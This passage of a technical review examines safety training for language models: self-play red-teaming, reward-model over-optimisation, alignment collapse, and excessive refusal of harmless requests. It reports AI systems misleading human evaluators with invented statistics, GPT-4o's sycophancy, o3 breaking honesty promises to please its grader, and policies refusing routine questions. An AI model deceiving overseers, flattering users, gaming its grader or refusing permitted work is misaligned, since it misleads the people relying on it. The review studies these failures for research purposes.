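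A theorem motivates the design. In the idealised game, a refusal always earns the defender zero. If the two players reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone, then no prompt can give the defender a negative reward. Otherwise the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The theorem therefore guarantees safe replies to every possible prompt, but only at equilibrium and only by the judge's measure of safety. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and the extra rewards make the real game differ from the idealised one.

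The experiments compare self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

| Training | Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone, with imitation | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
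| Self-play, with imitation | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, without imitation | 5.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% |

Self-play produced a safer model than training on fixed attacks did, and imitation preserved general ability but made the model somewhat less safe. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the prompts, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its prompts. However, in long conversations where another AI planned the attack, the attack success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

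Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely learned WildGuard's preferences. When they trained a smaller model with a different classifier, WildGuard still rated the trained model safer than the starting model. Two other model judges also found fewer successful attacks after self-play. These results are good evidence that the gains are not specific to one classifier, but they can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

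Self-RedTeam continuously generates new attacks and answers but never refits the judge. Like MART, it automates finding failures but leaves out the step that corrects the reward model.

### Recent projects with repeated preference training

Two recent projects use several cycles of preference optimisation without reinforcement learning. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic medical prompts, a quarter of them harmless and the rest harmful to varying degrees. In each of five cycles, each model answered the prompts and a judge classed each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal.

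Two training methods then used the labels. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad. DPO needs pairs, so the starting model wrote an opposite answer for each original one, and the judge checked it. Each cycle kept whichever of the two resulting models did better on a validation set.

The researchers first let each model judge its own answers, and used GPT-4o-mini as the outside evaluator after checking 200 of its judgements by hand. The results depended heavily on the model. After one cycle of DPO, the safety score of the medical model Meditron-8B rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless questions it refused or answered too cautiously also rose, from 17% to 79%.

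A model could score about 0.75 on this safety measure by refusing every prompt, because three quarters of the prompts are harmful. The paper's combined measure weights the safety score at 60% and answering harmless questions at 40%. On that measure, Meditron fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Each cycle kept either the KTO or the DPO version, so it could carry forward a model worse than the one it started with.

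As training continued, the models' errors as judges affected what they learned. Meditron underestimated how often it refused. Llama-8B was too cautious about harmless prompts from the start, and its wrongful refusals increased in later cycles. The smaller Llama-3B agreed most closely with GPT-4o-mini and kept a better balance.

Using Llama-3B to judge the other models reduced some of these problems but introduced new ones. Nghiem and colleagues tried the unmodified model and a version fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels. The fine-tuned version matched those labels 86% of the time on the first set of answers, but in later cycles it undercounted wrongful refusals, and the models trained with it refused more harmless questions. The unmodified judge overcounted wrongful refusals, and the models trained with it refused fewer harmless questions.

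Korea Telecom's researchers divide the work differently in *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Korean-language models. Crowdworkers write the prompts and label the answers. Language models generate the answers and produce extra ones meant to be of a specified quality, and crowdworkers correct the extra answers that miss it. Three cycles of supervised fine-tuning and DPO used about 17,000 prompts and 36,000 responses. The experiments used three open models, and the company may train its own products differently.

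The labelling resembles OpenAI's rules, but crowdworkers do the checking. A good response to a harmful request must refuse and give a reason, and it may add general information or a warning. The workers count these elements to give a score from 0 to 4. This leaves less to personal opinion, but the scoring table has no deduction for harmful content. A refusal followed by dangerous advice could still earn a point and count as safe, unless the worker removed the advice first.

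For the Llama model, the average score on two safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 78.3 in the first cycle and to 79.4 after the third. The Qwen model also made most of its progress in the first cycle. In a manual test, the share of safe responses from the Qwen model rose from 40% to 80%, but the test covered only 40 responses from each version and used the same scale as the training data.

Han and colleagues also show how much a model's responses depend on who writes the rules. Their policy forbids personal advice on medicine, law and finance. Under its template, a model should refuse to tell someone whether to repay a loan early and recommend seeing a professional. Many people would call that excessive, but a model trained on these labels would be following its instructions correctly.

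### What a self-rewarding model can guarantee

A model that judges its own answers could in principle run any number of rounds without outside help. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a simple version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to its answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The model $\pi_t$ is also the reference for the KL penalty. Substituting both into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

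$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round therefore makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This happens whether the first answer is harmless or explains how to build a bomb.

The theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure of its favourite answer. Write $y_T^*$ for the most probable answer after $T$ rounds. If each round uses $n$ samples, the share of prompts on which this answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is bounded, up to constants and logarithms, by

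$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the initial model is, as the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer. The other two constants come from the assumptions of the proof:

- the favourite answer always has a probability of at least $c$, for every prompt and in every round;
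- it always leads the second most likely answer by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability;
- the family of models under study contains the best solution to each round's training problem;
- $\beta$ is small, at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Fu and colleagues emphasise the term $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model. But their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. This means $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, which does not shrink, so extra rounds can at most halve their sum. The formula therefore supports repetition much less than the exponential term suggests.

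Even a stronger proof would be about the model's confidence, not about whether its answers are harmful. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards of this kind worked well on reasoning tasks, where a model's most probable answer may often be the correct one. There is no similar reason to expect its most probable answer to a dangerous request to be harmless. The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of self-judging used in the healthcare project, where the model explicitly classified its own answers.

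### What people still supply

| Method | Work done by models | Work done by people | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | harm comparisons, rewritten answers, most red-team prompts | principles, other red-team prompts, helpfulness comparisons | supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Rule-based rewards | checks against the rules, example responses | safety policy, rules, 518 labelled responses, helpfulness comparisons | supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
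| MART | new attacks, safety and helpfulness scores | 2,400 first prompts, comparisons behind the reward models | supervised fine-tuning |
| Self-RedTeam | new attacks, labels for harm and refusal | reward design, choice of judge and prompts | reinforcement learning, with imitation |
| Healthcare project | judgements, opposite answers | scoring rules, checks of prompts and judge | KTO and DPO |
| SURE | answers, extra examples | prompts, labels, corrections, templates | supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |

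Using a model to judge harm can save a lot of time and money. If each comparison took two minutes, people would have needed about 6,100 hours to make the 182,831 harm comparisons in Constitutional AI. At the wages Safe RLHF's annotators earned, that would have cost roughly $43,000 to $55,000, and the developer would have to pay again whenever the definition of harm changed. Model judges also spare people from reading some of the worst material, which is one reason Han and colleagues give for generating part of their data automatically.

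A single model judge is more consistent than a group of annotators, but it can be consistently wrong. If three annotators each misjudge about 20% of responses and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same error rate and the same mistakes are still wrong 20% of the time when they vote, and the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes because they are predictable. Using different judges or different principles helps only if it leads to different errors.

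People share blind spots too. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. Replacing those annotators with a model would not have fixed this if the written rule only required a hotline number.

Policies can also copy things from a model judge that have nothing to do with safety. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) studied a method in which a model with written refusal guidelines teaches a copy of itself without them, one token at a time. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between the two models, and 71% of those tokens involved only things like punctuation and word choice. *EOPSA* therefore trained the copy only on the tokens that mattered for safety. It also limited response length at first, because the teacher became less able to steer a response back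 to safety as the copy's unsafe opening grew longer.

People therefore have to keep auditing some answers in every round, including some that the model judge accepted. A single check before training isn't enough, because the judge's error can change. On MART's fixed test, the reward model's estimate of the harmful-response rate was 14 percentage points above the human estimate before the first round and 3 points below it after the last. Subtracting the original error from the final score would have given a negative rate.

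## When the model exploits errors in the reward model

Training favours the responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model tends to score the policy's responses too highly. This may have happened in MART.

### How selection finds the errors

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's scores add random errors with the same mean and standard deviation. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.5, but the response's true quality averages only 1.25, and the reward model's error makes up the rest.

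Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Halving the typical error raises the share of the score that reflects quality from 50% to 80%. Random errors of this kind waste effort, but they don't make stronger optimisation harmful, because expected quality still rises with the score.

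Quality can fall if the reward model greatly overrates one kind of response. Suppose one response in 200 apologises and then gives dangerous instructions. Such a response has a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it at 6, so it gets the highest score almost every time it is sampled.

| Responses sampled | Average score of the winner | True quality, random errors only | True quality, with the overrated response |
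|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 1.77 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 5.99 | 2.29 | −2.96 |

A developer who watched only the score would choose 1,000 samples and get the dangerous answer nearly every time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers can't observe true quality directly, but they can check one reward model against another. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' responses with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the responses a higher average score than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust.

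This test can miss errors that both reward models share, and two models trained on halves of the same dataset probably share many. So although disagreement between them is a clear warning, their agreement is only weak evidence that a policy is safe.

Earlier in the project, the researchers saw signs of over-optimisation for harmlessness in particular. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, where there were few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores were still well within the range.

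Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the whole rise and fall. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

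$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. For best-of-K sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The researchers chose the best-of-K formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

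Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-K sampling to achieve a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method cannot be applied to the other.

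Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation.

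These early experiments left open how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Raising $K$ well beyond $\ln M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The safe limit therefore grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 12.6, which increases the achievable gain by only about 17%.

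They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But their proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about the quality of the responses when choosing which pairs to compare. A new round breaks this assumption because earlier judgements have helped select the responses being compared. So the slow growth is a better guide to the value of extra comparisons within a round than to the value of another round.

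### Whether new rounds solve the problem

Gao and colleagues also predicted the benefit of repeating the cycle. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern, with gains that flattened after about three rounds. However, their most robust policies restarted each round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. New rounds do not recover the effort lost to random errors, which the formula includes in $\alpha$.

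The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model must be as reliable for the latest policy as the first one was for the original policy. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can fail because changing the policy also changes the next reward model's training data.

They describe this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's responses. If $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, the full effect of changing the policy is

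$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{ordinary update}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering}}$$

PPO and similar methods treat the reward model as fixed, so they use only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues prove that including both is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\rangle$$

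The first part is the reward model's usual score, also called the proxy reward. $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if this response had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of change in those parameters that would raise the policy's average score. The steering term is therefore positive if training the reward model on the response would raise that average score, and negative if it would lower it.

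If the labels are accurate, retraining lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Training a policy on the full reward accounts for these corrections in advance. An ordinary policy moves towards the overrated responses and may have found another flaw by the time retraining corrects their scores. The researchers call this cycle *alignment collapse*.

#### Correcting the update

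Gauthier and colleagues propose putting the missing term back, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. Computing it exactly is impractical for large models, so they consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. In a simplified setting where the true value $U$ is known, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\, v\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)$$

where $v$ measures how easily training changes the score and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a persuasive but dangerous answer has a score of 3 and a true value of 1, while a useful refusal has a score of 1.5 and a true value of 3. If $\gamma v$ is 0.5, the dangerous answer's reward falls to 2.0 and the refusal's rises to 2.25, so training now favours the refusal.

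Developers don't know the true value, so the researchers also designed a "lookahead" variant that compares the two most recent versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered a response's score relative to a reference response, the method treats the response as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and the method selected one for the policy to imitate. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences for training the reward model. The trained policies then answered 817 questions that test truthfulness, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

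| Policy compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version consulted the source of the preferences about all eight candidates before choosing one. Real developers lack this extra information, which may explain much of the gain. The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its benefit was small, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. Neither version noticeably reduced performance on general knowledge tests.

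The frozen model also favored text to which it assigned higher probability, so the experiment did not test human preferences or harm. The win rates compare trained policies with each other, so they do not show that ordinary training made the starting model worse.

#### Why the findings differ

The clearest evidence of collapse comes from the researchers' simulations, which seem to contradict the finding of Wolf and colleagues that over-optimisation shrinks over successive rounds. The conditions were very different:

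| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | reward model with 7 billion parameters | exact true values | frozen 1-billion-parameter model |
| Trained reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters | two layers of 32 units | only the last layer of an existing model |
| Data for retraining | all comparisons so far | latest 50 samples | newest comparisons |
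| Policy | restarted each round | continued | continued |
| Length | 4 rounds | 4,000 iterations | 500 iterations |

The first column describes Wolf's most reliable configuration. Label quality probably doesn't explain the difference, because the labels always came from the same source that defined good responses during training. Reward-model capacity and keeping old data seem more important. When Gauthier's team enlarged the simulated reward model to two layers of 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared. Even with the small reward model, ordinary training approached the best result when all the earlier samples were kept, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help.

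The two findings are therefore compatible. Retraining reduces over-optimisation if the reward model can represent the target and keeps learning from old mistakes, but can fail otherwise. So far, there is better evidence for using a larger reward model and pooling comparisons than for the proposed correction. But a reward model that can represent the target in a simulation may still be too simple to represent human judgements of harm.

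### When people approve of wrong answers

The labels in all these experiments were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that their study leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between people's labels and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with PPO and then asked people whether the outputs were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

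| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. To measure how often people accepted wrong outputs, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in this rate shows that the wrong outputs had become more convincing.

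In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about scientific publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test its evaluators wrote, even though it failed the full set of tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

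When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. Another round of the same kind of judgements is therefore unlikely to help, since a reward model that predicted them more accurately would only reproduce people's mistakes more faithfully.

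The experiment covered one round of training and measured correctness, not harm, but harm judgements can have the same weakness. A crowdworker with a few minutes to judge a long medical answer may prefer one with a confident tone and a plausible citation over one with a correct warning about dosage.

Giving judges more time, relevant expertise or reliable tests should reduce these errors. Researchers have also tried having AI systems criticise answers or debate them before a judge, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. Automatic detection cannot yet replace these measures. A method that read a model's internal activity spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on errors that arose in ordinary RLHF.

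#### The GPT-4o rollback

Approval can also mislead even when people accurately judge whether they like an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company said such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, and it began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

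OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how this can happen, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. A flattering reply scores 1 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a candid reply scores 2 and 1. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the candid reply gets the higher total, 1.9 to 1.2. If they have a weight of 50%, the flattering reply does, 2.0 to 1.5.

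The company partly repeated the mistake in its release tests, because its trials with real users, like the new reward, measured whether users liked the answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the rollback, says that the offline tests missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users in the trials responded well, which persuaded the company to release the model.

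Restarting the policy did not prevent the problem either. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says that it trains each update from a pretrained base model.

Withdrawing the update was the quickest remedy, and OpenAI could do so because it still had the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company also promised to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy in training and to add safeguards for honesty. For harm reduction, the main lesson is that developers should test for sycophancy separately and block the release of a model that clearly fails, even if users prefer it.

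### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is accurate throughout training. It might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores it, will reward and do that. Both strategies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test whether a model is more sensitive to its grader's preferences or to its developers'. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents about how OpenAI's models are graded. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. If the first copy then favors completing tasks over honesty more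 than the second does, the model is more sensitive to the grader.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during general capabilities training, before any safety training. The model could complete one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
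|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

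These results do not describe the released version of o3, which also had safety training, and the training run was not meant to reduce harm. The method also has side effects, since both sets of documents made the early version of the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But that alone would not explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger late in training.

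Another round of comparisons may not remove this tendency. If judges penalise a harmful answer, a model that aims for high scores may learn only what the grader now rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training situations may not help either, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score as well as one that shares the developers' aims. They recommend measuring the tendency throughout training. They also cite work on changing the training instructions to match the rewarded behaviour more closely, which can reduce the problem but does not reliably prevent it.

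### Telling the failures apart

All four failures can occur while the reward-model score is rising, so developers need different checks to identify them.

| Failure | How it shows | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | a separate reward model or human judges stop agreeing that responses are improving | early stopping, larger reward models, more and fresher comparisons |
| Alignment collapse | the gap returns after each retraining, often with a new kind of flaw | keeping old comparisons, larger reward models, possibly the steering correction |
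| Errors in human approval | approval rises, but careful checks find no improvement or new harm | more time and expertise for judges, reliable tests, separate tests for sycophancy |
| Pleasing the grader | behaviour changes with what the model believes the grader rewards | no dependable remedy yet, though developers can track it during training |

A second reward model trained on the same people's judgements helps detect over-optimisation, but it will probably reward the same persuasive errors as the first. Even expert review can miss a model that is pleasing its grader, because its answers may be good under review conditions.

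## When the model refuses harmless requests

A policy can score well on nearly every red-team prompt by declining to answer. It only has to recognise that a request looks risky, which is much easier than working out what a careful expert would say. The policy then starts declining safe requests that look risky too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Declining or deflecting such requests is called *excessive refusal*.

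### Exaggerated caution in an early assistant

Early in Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, the policy recommended therapy or other professional help.

The researchers attributed the refusals to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This lowers the reward for habitual refusal, but it doesn't teach the policy how to answer a sensitive question well. More red-team data of the same kind would not have helped much, because refusing already counted as the least harmful reply and the data contained few examples of better ways to decline.

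Larger reward models lost less accuracy on helpfulness when harmlessness was given more weight. When harmlessness comparisons counted ten times as much as normal, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

### What more safety data does

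In 2023, Meta measured how the amount of safety data affected Llama 2. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. With more safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

Wrongful refusals rose from one to eight in roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts, too few to affect the average. On Meta's 210 safe prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%.

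One example shows how the reward could encourage the model to refuse harmless requests. A prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on all the safety data replied that discussing such opinions was inappropriate in a professional setting. This reply scored 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety, while the reply from the version trained on no safety data scored 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety. A policy trained mainly on the safety score would learn to refuse requests like this one.

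Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Equilibrate RLHF* that adding more safety data makes a model "overly safe" without teaching it what a safe response requires. One of their examples is acetaminophen, a common painkiller whose name resembles acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A model that doesn't know the difference can avoid giving dangerous advice only by refusing to discuss either.

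The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, divide risky prompts into three groups: those that contain harmful facts or terms but no bad intent, those that express bad intent without explicitly harmful content, and those that do both. Safety on prompts with bad intent levelled off after about 3,000 training examples of that kind. Safety on prompts with harmful facts kept improving as the researchers added data, apparently because the model lacked the knowledge to recognise those facts. The final training set therefore contained 10,000 examples of harmful facts, 3,000 of bad intent and 1,000 of both, alongside about 260,000 general examples.

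The researchers also changed which parts of a response the model learns from. It learns only from tokens with above-average reward in a preferred response, and only from the remaining tokens in a rejected one. For example, if a rejected answer opens politely and then gives a dangerous dose, training should penalise the dose but not the opening.

| Llama 3 8B | Safety examples | Safe responses, hard prompts from a search app | Average on ability tests |
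|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 20,000 | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 60,000 | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Selected data and tokens | 14,000 | 90.2% | 67.9% |

Most of the safety gain seems to come from selecting tokens. In a separate test on the Qwen2 7B model, 75% of responses were safe after ordinary DPO on 14,000 examples, and selecting tokens raised this to 90%.

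The results are weaker evidence about excessive refusal. The ability tests cover subjects such as maths, reading and coding, and a score can fall for many reasons besides refusals. Tan and colleagues also define safety in a way that requires refusals many people would call excessive. In one example, the correct response to a question about a sensitive political event is a one-line apology.

### Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones

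A model can refuse safe requests even when every label in its training data is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the harmless wording in harmful prompts. A model that learns to refuse a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents may also associate filing cabinets and documents with refusal.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep the rest, so that the user asks how to open the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests refused 4% of these cleaned prompts. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When training also included answers to safe requests, it refused 71%. That rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals.

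Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe what happens during the updates. For a safe prompt $x$, they track how strongly the model favours a refusal over a helpful answer:

$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

Harmful examples tend to change the model's parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up. These changes also favor refusing the safe look-alike over answering it correctly, so training on harmful prompts can raise $m$. If $m$ rises from −1 to 0.5, the refusal goes from about a third as likely as the correct answer to 1.6 times as likely.

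The researchers removed these shared directions from the training updates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and trained the model to represent the two kinds of prompt more differently. This reduced excessive refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next-best method, without making the model less safe.

A simpler remedy is to train on answers to the cleaned prompts. Xue and colleagues tested this with PPO and a rule-based reward, as well as with supervised fine-tuning:

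| Safe prompts in PPO training | Safe counterparts of harmful requests refused | Difficult safe look-alikes refused | Harmful requests not refused, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests not refused, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10% | 17% | 86% | 85% |
| General instructions | 67% | 98% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Cleaned versions of harmful prompts | 18% | 57% | 25% | 10% |

The cleaned prompts prevented many wrongful refusals, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The cleaned prompts have the better overall score in the paper because the score weights both kinds of error equally, and a developer worried about severe harm might disagree with that weighting. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A safe answer that explained the risks without such a phrase would count as a successful attack, so the real loss of safety may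 be smaller than the measured loss.

Each round of red-teaming adds requests that the policy should decline, so matching them with similar harmless requests becomes more important over repeated rounds. A developer can write a safe counterpart for every successful attack and have annotators choose the best answer to each. The comparisons also need to include bad refusals, which were too rare in the human ratings that OpenAI first compared with its rule-based rewards.

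### Rewarding the content of the answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, changes what earns the reward. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tune the model on three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance when details would be dangerous, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness $h$ and another scores safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

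$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider goals in another way. With invented scores for the fireworks technician's request, the reward works out as follows:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing current and parts list | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| One-line apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards and a supplier checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

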